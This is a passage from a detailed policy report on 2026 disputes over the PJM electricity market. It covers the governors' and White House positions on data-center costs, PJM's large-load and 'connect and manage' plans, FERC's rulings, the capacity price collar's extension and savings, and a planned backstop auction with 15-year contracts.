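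No state had left by October 2026, when all 13 governors formally established their joint organization. Pritzker used the occasion to accuse PJM of putting "profits over people", according to Knapp. Shapiro was still criticizing PJM that November. He called its newly proposed rules "self-serving" and said they gave elected leaders "no meaningful voice", WISR's *Shapiro Critical Of New PJM Rules* reported.

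### Moore and the Republican governors

Moore presented the agreement mainly as protection for households. In *Governor Moore Calls on PJM to Lower Energy Costs*, the Maryland Governor's Office said he wanted Maryland families and businesses to have a reliable grid "without shouldering the cost of sky-high energy bills". It described the price cap as a way to freeze capacity costs until the end of the decade while PJM reformed its market. At the White House, Moore also called for an energy strategy that included solar, wind and nuclear power, which set him apart from the administration.

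The Republican governors had different reasons for signing, and some said little about them. Youngkin's state, Virginia, has the country's largest cluster of data centers. At the Philadelphia conference, which he led with Shapiro, he again asked for two state-chosen seats on PJM's board and said that Virginia would "need to decide what's best for Virginia". In April 2026 his Democratic successor, Abigail Spanberger, also joined other governors in pressing PJM to make data centers pay their fair share, according to the Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Spanberger Joins Bipartisan Group of Governors Continuing to Push PJM* (2026).

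DeWine explained his reasons for signing more fully than any other Republican governor, in a letter sent to PJM's board on February 13 (Ohio Governor's Office, 2026). He wrote that Ohio needed abundant, affordable and reliable power to keep attracting manufacturers. He accepted that data centers were "driving historic energy demand" but did not want other customers to face higher bills or a less reliable grid as a result.

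He also listed what Ohio had already done. It was one of the first states to approve special rates that make data centers pay for the grid equipment they require. A new law shortened permitting for power plants and made it easier to build them on a customer's own site, where a data center could run without drawing on the regional grid. DeWine had announced a $100 million fund for natural gas and nuclear projects, and developers had applied to build more than 5,000 MW of new gas plants since January 2025. He did not mention wind or solar, or repeat the administration's attacks on Biden or PJM.

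Morrisey's reasons are the hardest to establish. When reporters asked in 2025 why he had not joined the other governors' group, he did not answer directly, saying that "sometimes you approach things strategically". He pointed to his plan to raise West Virginia's generating capacity from 15 GW to 50 GW by 2050, mostly with nonrenewable sources, and to make the state "an even greater exporter of electricity".

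In *White House, Governors Call Out PJM on Data Center Costs* (2026), published by the West Virginia broadcaster MetroNews, a former policy director for the utility American Electric Power argued that 15-year contracts would bring the state new plants, jobs, tax revenue and sales of its gas and coal. He wrote that the state's customers had little to lose because many of its utilities own their plants and do not depend on PJM's auctions, and some have capacity to sell when prices rise. This is his reading of the state's interest, and Morrisey may have had other reasons for supporting the plan.

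### The letter from Illinois and New Jersey

Pritzker and Murphy supported the principles, and in their January 16 letter to PJM's board they called the agreement a first step toward making data centers pay their fair share. But they warned that "the details matter" and that PJM had to put the public interest first in carrying it out.

The two governors used much of the letter to claim credit for the ideas. They wrote that they had worked together since 2025 to influence PJM's rules for data centers. They had asked PJM to encourage data centers to bring their own power plants, protect existing customers from shutoffs through a reliability backstop, and extend the price cap. They said they were glad the Trump administration had recognized the merits of these efforts and a crisis "occurring on their watch", though Wright and Burgum had blamed that crisis on Biden.

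Pritzker and Murphy endorsed two of the demands, calling the price cap and the charges on data centers "critical measures to protect ratepayers". They also repeated their call for PJM to fix the process for connecting new plants. But they warned that new plants would take time to build and that the cap would control costs only for the next few years. In the meantime, they said, residents should not have to pay for costs they did not cause or go without reliable power.

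Their strongest reservations concerned clean energy and federal interference. They wanted PJM to make sure that the growth of "clean, cheap energy" would "not be sabotaged", because they said this growth would lower costs and help the economy. They also wanted any reform of the capacity market to take "care to respect the independence of energy regulators" and to protect clean power from "federal interference".

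The two governors did not say which regulators they meant. They probably meant at least FERC, since most of the demands needed its approval and Trump had appointed its chair. The governors had reason to want quick approval, but a FERC that took orders from the White House could also approve rules that favored fossil fuels.

Their last demand was for a stronger state role inside PJM. They promised to keep fighting until they saw lower bills, "not empty promises".

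### Common ground and gaps in the text

| Issue | Administration | Governors | In the Statement of Principles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer price cap | Agreed to it | Shapiro's condition for taking part | Yes |
| 15-year contracts for new plants | Its own proposal | Agreed to it; two had already sought a backstop | Yes |
| Data centers pay for new plants | Wanted it | Wanted it and promised to help through state regulators | Yes |
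| Faster grid connections | Agreed to it | A long-standing demand | Yes |
| Preference for coal, gas and nuclear | Wanted it | Divided | Unclear |
| More power for states inside PJM | Did not ask for it | Most wanted it | No |

The signers did not specify which kinds of plants could win the 15-year contracts. The Energy Department promised "reliable baseload power", and Akin summarized the auction as one for "new baseload generation". Latham & Watkins described it as one for "new capacity resources", which could include a battery or a solar farm. The governors' promise in the National Energy Dominance Council's *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (2026) refers only to "new capacity". This broad wording allowed Burgum to promise baseload plants while Moore, who had signed the same document, called for solar and wind.

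The agreement also let data centers avoid the new charges by agreeing to cut their use when power was short, but it left the practical terms to PJM and the states. By June 2026 the PJM Governors' Collaborative was asking PJM to restore a stricter plan, with mandatory region-wide cuts by large loads that had not secured new capacity of their own.

Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Axios that it was unclear how the program would work or fit with existing state and federal law, and that it might require significant changes to those laws. In an April letter to Mills, the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026) welcomed PJM's efforts to secure "truly new capacity resources" through the auction, which suggests the governors did not want the long contracts to go to existing plants.

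## PJM's own plan of January 16, 2026

Hours after the White House event, PJM's board released its own plan for dealing with data centers. Parts of it resembled the Statement of Principles, but the board had been working toward it since August 2025 and also faced a deadline from FERC. In a December 2025 order about data centers that share a site with a power plant, FERC had told PJM to report by January 19 on faster connections for new plants, its backstop rules, load forecasting and flexible demand. The board's plan, released the Friday before that deadline, covered all four topics.

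### Twelve proposals and no consensus

PJM can use an accelerated consultation process, the Critical Issue Fast Path, for urgent problems. PJM's staff, its members and outside groups present competing proposals, the members cast advisory votes, and the board decides. The board opened a fast path on large loads in August 2025. It produced 12 proposals but no consensus.

The board therefore took parts from several proposals and credited their sources in its *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). The changes to load forecasts and the faster connection track came mainly from PJM's staff. For the backstop, the board wanted to further study ideas from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, the power plant owners Constellation and Talen, and CPower, which pays customers to cut demand. It based its plan for cutting back power to data centers on proposals from state legislators, the Natural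 Resources Defense Council and consumer advocates.

The governors of Pennsylvania, Virginia, New Jersey and Maryland had submitted a joint proposal with two utility companies, Exelon and PPL, and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. The proposal was meant to help data centers bring new power plants with them. The board welcomed the effort but noted that PJM could not carry it out, since states control things such as power plant permits and sites.

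### What the board decided

The board defined a large load as an addition of at least 50 MW at one connection point. It declined to set up a separate queue for large loads or to limit their connection in other ways.

| Issue | What the signers asked for | What the board decided in January |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Extend it to two more auctions | Ask for comments by January 30 |
| Backstop auction | Start by September 2026, with 15 years of price certainty | Start work at once, with the terms still to be settled |
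| Backstop costs | Charge suppliers with new data centers first | Consider charging suppliers that growing demand has left short |
| Load forecast | Count only large loads with a real commitment | Tighten the rules in time for the 2027 forecast |
| New power plants | Speed up connection studies | Open a faster track by August 2026 |
| Capacity market | Have new rules ready for the auction then planned for May 2027 | Finish an analysis by mid-2026, then plan changes |
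| Large loads without new supply | Charge them for the backstop unless they agree to cut their use | Cut them back first when power is short |

Utility Dive noted that the two documents overlapped. They agreed most closely on the need for a backstop and better forecasts. The board would neither extend nor reject the price collar without more comments. It also wanted to discuss the design of the backstop with PJM's members, a step the signers considered unnecessary.

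The board went further than the Statement of Principles on the last item in the table, cutting back large loads that lack supply. Latham & Watkins observed that the Statement did not directly address this. The signers had made cuts optional, but under the board's plan a data center without enough new supply would face them whether or not it had agreed, and its supplier would still have to pay for capacity.

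### Bring your own new generation

The board encouraged data centers to bring their own new generation, either by building enough new capacity to cover their demand or by paying someone else to build it. The plant does not have to be next to the data center. A load-serving entity or a state could also arrange the new supply.

PJM would measure that supply in discounted megawatts, as it does in the capacity auction. It gave eight-hour batteries a 70% credit for 2027/28. At that rate, a 500 MW data center that relied only on such batteries would need about 714 MW of them.

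The plan was voluntary, and the board did not want to limit the growth of data centers. PJM's authority covers its dealings with load-serving entities, not with their retail customers, so PJM would compare each entity's new generation with the forecast growth in its large loads. States would decide what to require of each data center.

The board offered two incentives, the faster connection track and protection from being cut back before other customers. FERC approved the track on June 9, 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026).

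The second incentive may be weak. The board expected cuts to be rare and short, and it suggested that data centers could switch to their backup generators. A company that already owns generators might rather run them for a few hours a year than pay for a new power plant. Cuts would have to be frequent or costly to change that preference, and the board was trying to avoid frequent cuts.

### Connect and manage

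A data center that did not bring enough supply could still connect to the grid, but it would be among the first to lose grid power in a shortage. The board called this approach "connect and manage".

PJM already relies on demand response, in which customers earn money by agreeing to cut their electricity use on request. When supplies run low, it calls on "pre-emergency" demand response before taking more drastic steps. Under connect and manage, large loads without enough new supply would have to cut their use before PJM called on pre-emergency demand response.

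The board chose this order to protect demand response. Rapid data center growth could cause many more shortages, and if PJM called on demand response each time, customers who had signed up for occasional cuts might leave the program. The board also hoped the risk of cuts would push data centers to secure capacity or become more flexible.

In a shortage, the January plan would have worked roughly as follows:

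1. PJM would calculate how much demand the region had to cut.
2. It would divide the cuts among utilities, having warned them in advance how large their shares might be. The board wanted to explore basing these shares on how much each had contributed to the shortfall in reserves.
3. The utilities would decide which customers to cut, following any rules set by their states.

Suppose PJM had to cut 1,000 MW and one utility's area had caused 60% of the shortfall. That utility might have to cut 600 MW, ideally from its new data centers.

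PJM could not take the third step itself. A data center usually buys its power from a local utility or a retail supplier, so it is a retail customer under state authority and PJM's tariff does not cover it. The board acknowledged that PJM "does not have authority to direct individual retail loads to curtail demand". The January plan therefore depended on states and utilities to ensure that the cuts applied to data centers and not to homes.

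### Why data centers stayed in the capacity market

PJM would buy capacity even for customers who will be the first to lose power in a shortage, although leaving them out of the auction might lower the price. The board gave two reasons for keeping them in.

The board first argued that leaving these loads out probably would not lower the price, because it expected supplies to become so tight that the price would stay at the top of the demand curve even without them.

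The other reason was that these data centers would stop paying for capacity, leaving existing customers to cover their share. If the data centers made up 10% of demand and PJM still bought the same amount of capacity at the same price, everyone else would pay about 11% more.

Both reasons depend on the price staying high, but the market monitor's figures for the 2027/28 auction suggest that it might not have. Leaving out data centers that did not exist yet would have cut that auction's cost by about $6.2 billion and saved other customers far more than they lost. But the board was thinking of later auctions and expected the shortage to get worse.

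The January plan was also a poor deal for data centers without new supply, since they would help pay for capacity and still be the first to have their power cut. The board did not offer to pay them for reducing their use.

### The market monitor's complaint

The market monitor wanted stronger protection for existing customers. In a complaint to FERC, it argued that PJM must provide reliable service to everyone and that connecting data centers without enough capacity would worsen service for all other customers, the trade publication RTO Insider reported.

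The monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could add large data centers only when it had enough transmission and capacity to serve them reliably. It also wanted PJM to write this rule into its tariff, according to the New York State Reliability Council's summary, *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026).

The board's plan took the opposite approach, letting data centers connect but cutting their power when necessary to protect other customers. The board argued that cutting power to some large loads for a few hours a year was reasonable if it prevented a wider outage.

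FERC denied the complaint on March 23, 2026, finding that the monitor had not shown that PJM's tariff was unjust or unreasonable, or that PJM was breaking its own rules. The commission acknowledged, however, that the monitor had raised "very important issues" about reliability. The decision meant that PJM did not have to turn data centers away, but it did not settle whether PJM could require utilities to reduce data centers' power before other customers'.

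### The members' vote in June

The board had hoped to introduce "connect and manage" by the end of 2026. It first sent the idea through an ordinary consultation, then combined it with the backstop in a second fast path.

PJM's members voted on June 30 to reject the staff's proposals and back a plan promoted by an industry group for the largest cloud companies, according to *PJM divided over data center response ahead of key actions* (Aton, 2026). They also supported buying new capacity in the autumn.

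That plan was probably the coalition proposal for the backstop that the board discussed a month later. The proposal had more than two-thirds support among members, weighted by member type. It would have let buyers choose how much new capacity to sign up for. The board rejected it because voluntary sign-ups might not cover the region's shortfall.

State regulators and consumer advocates also wrote to the board before it decided. Virginia's utility regulator sent a joint letter with the Data Center Coalition, and regulators in Ohio and West Virginia wrote separately. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, the Citizens Utility Board of Illinois and a group of industrial customers wrote about how states could divide the costs among retail customers. The board agreed that states would have to divide these costs and promised to give them information from a new registry of large loads.

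### The stricter plan of July 27

The board announced its decision in PJM's second *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), signed by the board's new chair, Paula Conboy. By then two capacity auctions in a row had fallen well short of the reliability requirement, and PJM expected new large loads to add about 70 GW of demand by 2038.

The board renamed "connect and manage" to "Interim Resource Adequacy Service". It explained that the plan covered the quality of service after a data center connects, and that a separate FERC case would cover the connection itself.

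Under the January plan, utilities and states would have chosen which customers to cut. Now PJM would require the utilities that deliver power to create a special service for new large loads. The service would apply to loads that, as of June 1, 2027, did not bring enough capacity and that PJM could not otherwise serve at the one-day-in-ten-years standard. These customers would still face cuts before pre-emergency demand response.

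This version was closer to the governors' June request for mandatory cuts across the region. It also added payments to data centers for verified cuts, at a FERC-approved rate that utilities would have to set up. States would decide who paid for the program and which data centers were entitled to payment. Companies could waive the payment, in keeping with the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

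The board also partly reversed its position on the capacity market. Starting with the auction for 2029/30, PJM would leave new large loads out of demand if they went beyond those in the 2028/29 forecast. An excluded data center would count toward demand only from the year when enough new supply to cover it entered the auction.

In January the board warned that leaving data centers out would shift costs to existing customers. In July it argued that existing customers should not face higher capacity costs because of data centers that brought no supply. Its July letter did not discuss this reversal. Either argument can be right, depending on the capacity price. If the price stays at its maximum, existing customers lose the data centers' contribution and gain nothing, but if it falls, they could save much more than they lose.

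### FERC's rejection

The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said FERC's response would affect utility investment, the timing of data center projects, and who bore the costs and risks of a shortage (quoted in Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*).

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan, including the interim service and PJM's "bring your own new capacity" rules. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan for cutting back large loads intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry publication, wrote in *Strike Two* (2026) that FERC kept two small pieces and rejected the rest mostly because of state authority.

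The change between January and July helps explain the first objection. In January, the board recognized that PJM could not choose which retail customers to cut. In July, it tried to reach the same customers indirectly by telling utilities what kind of service to give them. Although the governors had asked for mandatory cuts, FERC rejected the plan largely to protect their states' powers.

Federal law prohibits undue discrimination between customers in services that FERC regulates. The concern is that, under PJM's plan, a new 100 MW data center without its own supply could lose power before an older one of the same size, although both would put the same strain on the grid in a shortage. The board argued that new customers who arrive without enough capacity should not make service less reliable for existing ones.

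FERC's decision left decisions about cutting power to data centers largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A state could still require a data center to bring new supply or accept cuts as a condition of retail service, but the region would have no common rule. Because the states share one grid, a state with strict rules could still face shortages caused partly by data centers in a state with loose ones.

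PJM's next proposal covered the stage before a data center connects. Howland (2026) reported on November 17, in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, that PJM had asked FERC to let it study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review.

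## Extending the price cap on capacity auctions

The signers asked PJM to extend its cap on capacity prices to two more auctions. PJM's board agreed in February 2026, and FERC approved the full extension on April 28. Approval was quick and easy because PJM only had to continue a rule that FERC had approved a year earlier.

### Shapiro's complaint and the first price collar

After the price jump of July 2024, PJM's rules would have let the price in the next auction rise to about $500 per MW-day. In December 2024 Shapiro filed his complaint with FERC, arguing that flaws in the auction would unnecessarily cost consumers billions of dollars. Moore and other governors supported him. The complaint went to a regulator rather than a court, although Shapiro says that he "sued" PJM.

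He and PJM settled in January 2025. The next month PJM asked FERC to lower the ceiling to about $325 and add a floor of about $175, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). Both limits would apply to the auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28. FERC accepted them in April 2025, reasoning that a narrower range of prices would make the market less volatile.

Because PJM proposed the new limits itself, Shapiro no longer had to prove that the existing ceiling was unjust or unreasonable.

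The floor protects power plant owners. The ceiling limits their revenue when supply is short, and the floor would make up some of the difference if the region ever had a surplus. The $175 floor is higher than any region-wide price in the decade before 2025/26. Every auction under the collar has cleared at the ceiling, so the floor has not yet cost customers anything.

### How the collar changes the demand curve

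In a shortage, the sellers' offers run out before they reach PJM's demand curve. Troutman Energy Report explains that PJM then draws a vertical line up from the last offer and sets the price where the line meets the curve. Even if every plant had offered its capacity at $100, each would receive the much higher price on the curve.

Without the collar, the 2028/29 curve would have started at about $555, fallen to half of that at 101.5% of the reliability requirement, and reached zero at 106%. The collar caps the price at $325 and sets a floor of $175. On these figures, the price stays at $325 until supply reaches about 101% of the requirement, so a region that is 1% short of capacity pays the same price as one that is 10% short. The price falls only between about 101% and 103%, a range of roughly 3,300 MW.

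The two limits change slightly from year to year. PJM set them at $256.75 and $138.25 per megawatt of a plant's full output, and each year it converts them to prices per discounted megawatt by dividing by the credit it gives a standard new gas plant. That credit was 79% for 2028/29, giving limits of $325 and $175. For 2029/30 it is 76%, so the limits rise to $337.83 and $181.91, according to PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). The small changes in the auction price since July 2025 come from this conversion, not from changes in supply or demand.

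### From a survey to FERC's approval

On January 16, PJM's board left open whether to extend the price cap and asked for comments. Many of the replies in PJM's *Question 1 Responses* came from households that sent nearly identical text. They wanted a cap no higher than $325 and no floor, and they asked PJM to delay the next auction if it let the cap expire.

Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington, supported the collar as it was. So did American Municipal Power, which cited the Statement of Principles. Talen, which owns power plants and would earn more without a ceiling, also supported an extension while PJM set up the backstop auction. The owners of the Big Sandy plant and two others opposed any extension, arguing that it would delay new construction.

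Some companies and groups made their proposals later, in comments to FERC. Together with the survey, these comments show how far apart the positions were:

| Who | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility | $175 | $94 |
| Households and environmental groups | $325 or less | None |
| Market monitor | About $325 | None |
| Exelon, Talen and American Municipal Power | About $325 | About $175 |
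| AlphaGen and Vistra, power plant owners | About $420 | Not specified |
| Big Sandy and two other plants | No extension | No extension |

The board decided on February 12 to seek the extension. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) cited the survey and the support of the White House and the 13 governors. The Statement of Principles probably helped, since the board had not committed to an extension four weeks earlier. But utilities and customers had also asked for one, so the board might have reached the same decision without the signers' support.

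PJM filed the proposal with FERC on February 27. PJM expected supply to stay tight and wanted stable prices while it worked on the backstop auction and a redesign of the capacity market.

Two power plant owners, Constellation and Earthrise, protested the extension, calling it "a stark limitation on the operation of market forces". They particularly opposed a cap for 2029/30 because no one had studied how it would interact with the backstop auction. FirstEnergy, a utility company, also protested, but because it thought PJM should do more to hold prices down.

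In its reply, PJM (2026) argued that a ceiling of $175 might be too low even to keep existing plants open. It added that the developers of some new plants had already made binding commitments to offer their capacity in the next auction and would need more than $175 to recover their costs. PJM told the power plant owners who wanted a higher ceiling that its proposal was reasonable and that FERC did not have to look for a better one.

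The market monitor supported the ceiling but wanted no floor. It argued that plants that earn enough from selling electricity may need little or no capacity revenue, so the price should be free to fall to zero. PJM replied that the floor gave investors some certainty and showed them that interventions in the market would not be "one-sided". FERC had already rejected the monitor's argument in 2025, finding that the benefits of a temporary floor outweighed the risk of buying too much capacity.

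Two free-market think tanks, the Commonwealth Foundation and the Buckeye Institute, also objected that a single ceiling for the whole region would subsidize Virginia, Maryland and New Jersey, whose climate policies they blamed for plant closures. PJM answered that prices differ between zones because of transmission limits and could still differ under the collar.

FERC accepted the extension on April 28. According to Troutman Energy Report, the commission found that the price collar would still let prices signal a need for new capacity while protecting customers from higher costs. It also stressed that the collar was temporary and would keep the market stable while PJM considered larger reforms.

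### The July 2026 auction

PJM had planned to hold the 2028/29 auction in June 2026, but announced the results on July 14. The price was $325 in every zone. PJM bought 138,318 MW, and utilities that supply themselves committed another 10,864 MW. The total was 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement, a slightly larger shortfall than in December 2025. PJM expected a reserve margin of 14.7%, below its target of 20%. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, thought the results added to existing "alarm bells" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*).

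PJM bought about 3,800 MW more than in the December 2025 auction, but very little of it came from new construction. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists 317 MW from new plants and 208 MW from upgrades, for a total of 525 MW, down from 774 MW in December 2025 and 2,668 MW in July 2025.

Most of the increase came from existing plants. Natural gas capacity grew by 5,639 MW. According to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, about half of that came from PJM giving gas plants more credit for reliability, and roughly 2,000 MW came from coal plants that had switched to gas. Some plants that had skipped the previous auction also returned.

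Giving plants more credit did little to close the gap because PJM measures the requirement in the same discounted megawatts. The fleet's average credit rose from 77.2% to about 78.3%, which added about 2,300 MW to the requirement. The higher demand forecast added about 1,300 MW.

PJM also simulated the auction without the collar, using the same offers. The price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the ComEd zone, which covers Chicago and northern Illinois. Total payments would have risen from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion. The extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more capacity, and the region would still have been more than 6,700 MW short.

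The ComEd result shows a drawback of using one ceiling everywhere. A high price in one zone is meant to show developers where the region most needs plants, and the collar removed that signal, as PJM executive Stu Bresler acknowledged when he announced the results. The think tanks had worried about hidden subsidies to Virginia, Maryland and New Jersey, but in this auction the ceiling gave the most relief to northern Illinois.

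### The December 2026 auction

PJM planned to hold the auction for 2029/30, the last one covered by the extension, on December 9, 2026. It had raised the reliability requirement by 2,699 MW to 158,712 MW. If PJM and the self-supplying utilities secured only as much capacity as they did in July, the region would be about 9,500 MW short. The price will therefore probably reach the ceiling again, this time at $337.83.

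As of December 2, the auction date had not changed. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that state consumer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM in November to delay the auction until it could take data centers out of the forecast. They warned that customers could pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

PJM's board refused to delay the auction. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that PJM had set the date in November 2024 and that a delay so close to it "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole". She also called the price cap an important protection for customers.

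On November 27, consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked FERC to postpone the auction and order a separate one for data centers. They argued that the commission might be unable to undo the results, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM replied three days later that FERC could not properly decide such a "sweeping change" in an emergency case. It also cited the price cap, which Governor Moore had helped to win, as a reason not to give his state the further protection it wanted. Moore's office backed the advocates.

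### Did the cap save $27 billion?

When the governors signed the Statement of Principles, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office estimated that extending the cap would save customers up to $27 billion over two years, including $5 billion in Pennsylvania. Only one of the two auctions has taken place, so the estimate is still partly a forecast.

The first half is arithmetically sound. In the July auction, the cap lowered the price in most of the region by $229.72 per MW-day. Over 138,318 MW and 365 days, that comes to $11.6 billion. Without the cap, the ComEd zone would have paid another $222 per MW-day on about 21,000 MW, which adds $1.7 billion. The two amounts add up to the $13.3 billion in PJM's simulation.

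The December auction would have to save another $13.7 billion for the total to reach $27 billion. If PJM bought the same amount of capacity as in July, the average price without a cap would have to be about $609. That is possible because PJM estimates that ComEd can import 68% less power in an emergency than it assumed for the previous auction, so prices there could again have risen far above those in the rest of the region.

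Shapiro also claims $18.2 billion in savings from the first two auctions under the collar. PJM's simulations support the figure for the second auction but not for the first:

| Delivery year | Price with the cap | Simulated price without it | Difference in payments | Shapiro's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | About $2.9 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | About $9.7 billion | $9.9 billion |
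| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | $13.3 billion | Part of the $27 billion |

(The simulated prices are for most of the region. The last two differences include higher prices in one zone each year, Dominion and then ComEd.)

The $8.3 billion is close to what the cap would have saved if the price had otherwise risen to the old ceiling of about $500. In PJM's simulation, the price would have risen only to $388.57. By July 2026, Shapiro's office was estimating total savings of roughly $45 billion across all four auctions, including one PJM had not yet held. In PJM's simulations, the cap saved about $26 billion in the first three.

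Even that figure depends on several assumptions, the most important being that supply would have stayed the same without the collar. PJM used sellers' actual offers and noted that it does not know how they would have changed. If a higher ceiling had attracted more capacity, the price might have been lower than in the simulation, and the cap would have saved less. But the region was so short of capacity that sellers would have had to offer thousands more megawatts before the price started to fall.

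The calculation also assumes that customers pay the auction price for every megawatt. Because of long-term contracts and utility-owned plants, customers as a whole saved less than $13.3 billion. For a home that is responsible for 3 kW and pays the full auction price, the difference is about $21 a month.

The estimated savings depend on what would have replaced the cap. PJM's simulation assumes that the price could have risen to the top of the normal demand curve. If the alternative had been the $420 ceiling that AlphaGen wanted, the extended cap would have saved about $4.8 billion in the July auction. A compromise of some kind was at least possible, because many governors, utilities and consumer advocates opposed higher prices.

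### Does the cap keep new plants from being built?

High prices are supposed to attract new supply. After the July 2025 auction, an industry press release, pv magazine's *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, blamed the shortage on years of low prices and called for investment instead of more political intervention. If politicians hold prices down whenever supply is short, investors lose the years in which they expected to earn the most. PJM had asked for the extension, but even it acknowledged in its report on the July 2026 auction that a cap can reduce investment and supply.

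Supporters of the cap reply that one-year prices were not getting new plants built anyway. PJM held the July auction only about 23 months before the delivery year, too late for even a price of $555 to get a new gas plant built by June 2028. Exelon expected little new generation to start operating before 2030, with or without a cap.

If new plants cannot come online in time, most of the extra money goes to existing ones. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers, called this a "windfall" in a filing with FERC, which it describes in *Capacity market price cap still needed to protect customers from paying windfalls*. Delaware's public advocate called it "a wealth transfer from consumers", CoastTV reported.

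Constellation, which owns a large fleet of nuclear plants, sold 18,875 MW in the July auction for about $2.2 billion, Power Magazine reported. At the prices in PJM's simulation, it would have received about $2.4 billion more for the same capacity. The extra money might have helped pay for upgrades or for keeping plants open longer, but Constellation would not have had to spend it that way.

Higher prices can still help in the short run by keeping old plants open or persuading customers to cut their use. In the July auction, only 77 MW of year-round capacity went unsold because its owners wanted more than $325, which suggests this effect was small. But owners who knew the cap in advance might not have bothered to offer more expensive capacity. PJM also accepted that some owners who failed to sell their capacity might sell it to neighboring regions instead.

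The long-run effect is harder to judge because it depends on what investors expect. PJM estimated that a new gas turbine needed about $289 per MW-day from the capacity market, less than the $325 ceiling. But East Kentucky Power Cooperative, a utility, cited a figure of $870 from a report by PJM's consultants, the Brattle Group. PJM explained that the $870 figure assumed a plant could count on the high price for only five years.

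The gap between these two figures explains much of the disagreement. A developer who expects the market to pay about $300 for decades could build under the cap. One who expects prices to collapse after a few years would need far more than $325, perhaps more than the $555 the uncapped auction would have paid. Removing the cap for two auctions would not have reassured that developer about prices over the following 20 years.

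The cap also has little direct effect on a completely new plant. A developer who ordered a turbine in 2026 would probably open the plant in about 2030 or later, and the cap ends in May 2030, so the plant would receive few or no capped payments. The greater danger is that investors will expect politicians to extend the cap again. Investors have some reason to expect this, because PJM first presented the cap as a measure for two auctions and then applied it to four.

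After the July auction, Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). She concluded that the current system was failing to bring either new capacity or more demand response, both of which the region badly needed. Demand response fell by about 280 MW between the December and July auctions.

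The auction results cannot show how much of this is due to the cap. The amount of new capacity fell in each of the last two auctions, which fits the argument that the cap discourages building. But developers would have had to start many of those plants years earlier, before the cap existed, when capacity prices were very low. PJM's region-wide auction price has never exceeded $333.44, so there is no direct evidence of how much new capacity a price of $555 would attract.

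Applications to connect to PJM's grid are also hard to interpret as evidence of investors' interest. Todd Snitchler, who leads a trade group for power plant owners, cited 811 projects that had applied, totaling about 220 GW, as a sign that competition was working. The applications show that the cap has not driven developers away, but many of the projects may never be built, and some developers may be counting more on long contracts with data centers than on the capacity auction.

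In *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, Greene and Willey (2026) blamed the price spikes on the region's heavy dependence on short-term prices, not on competition itself. Some plant owners had reached a similar conclusion about new construction. Talen supported the collar but told PJM that the backstop auction would be "the way to get something built." AlphaGen insisted that any deal include such an auction, even if the ceiling were $420.

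## An emergency auction with 15-year contracts for new power plants

The signers asked PJM to start an auction for new capacity by September 2026 and to give the winning plants 15 years of price certainty. PJM designed the auction and planned to take the first bids on September 30, the last day that would have met the deadline. FERC suspended the plan on September 29, and PJM now intends to take bids from March 1 to 28, 2027.

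The ordinary capacity auction sets prices only one year at a time, but a bank financing a gas plant wants to know what the plant will earn over a much longer period.

### The three-auction rule

PJM's tariff already allowed a backstop purchase for lasting shortages, but only if the region missed the reliability requirement in three capacity auctions in a row, according to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Workshop* (2026). In January 2026 the region had missed it only once by PJM's count, and the next two auctions were due in June and December, so PJM could not have used the rule by September. On the day of the White House event, PJM's board told its staff to find a way to act sooner.

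The existing rule left most of the auction's design open, so PJM still had to decide which plants could compete, how much to buy, what to pay and whom to charge. *PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, a February 2026 study by the consulting firm Aurora Energy Research, called the rule's provisions broad and poorly suited to the situation.

The region missed the requirement a second time in July 2026. If it misses it again in the December 9 auction, which is likely, it will meet the old rule's condition more than two months before the new bidding opens. The signers' demand has therefore not produced an auction any sooner than the old rule might have. But without the demand and the board's own order, PJM would probably have started designing the auction much later.

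### Who bids and who pays

In PJM's design, power plant developers bid for the 15-year contracts, each naming the price at which it would supply new capacity. PJM chooses among the bids, and load-serving entities pay the winners. Technology companies would pay indirectly, through their power suppliers, if states arrange for the costs to reach them. Some early press reports instead described technology companies as the bidders.

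PJM considered an idea close to what the press reported. At a February 6 workshop, its staff preferred direct contracts between new power plants and new data centers, according to Aurora Energy Research. PJM's members also backed a voluntary plan in June, but the board chose a central purchase instead.

A technology company can still buy capacity directly from a developer under a private contract, and PJM has set up a separate process to encourage such contracts.

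### From March to September and back to March

PJM first proposed to hold the auction in March 2027. In its April proposal, *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), it wanted to give data centers and developers time to sign private contracts before it bought whatever capacity was still missing.

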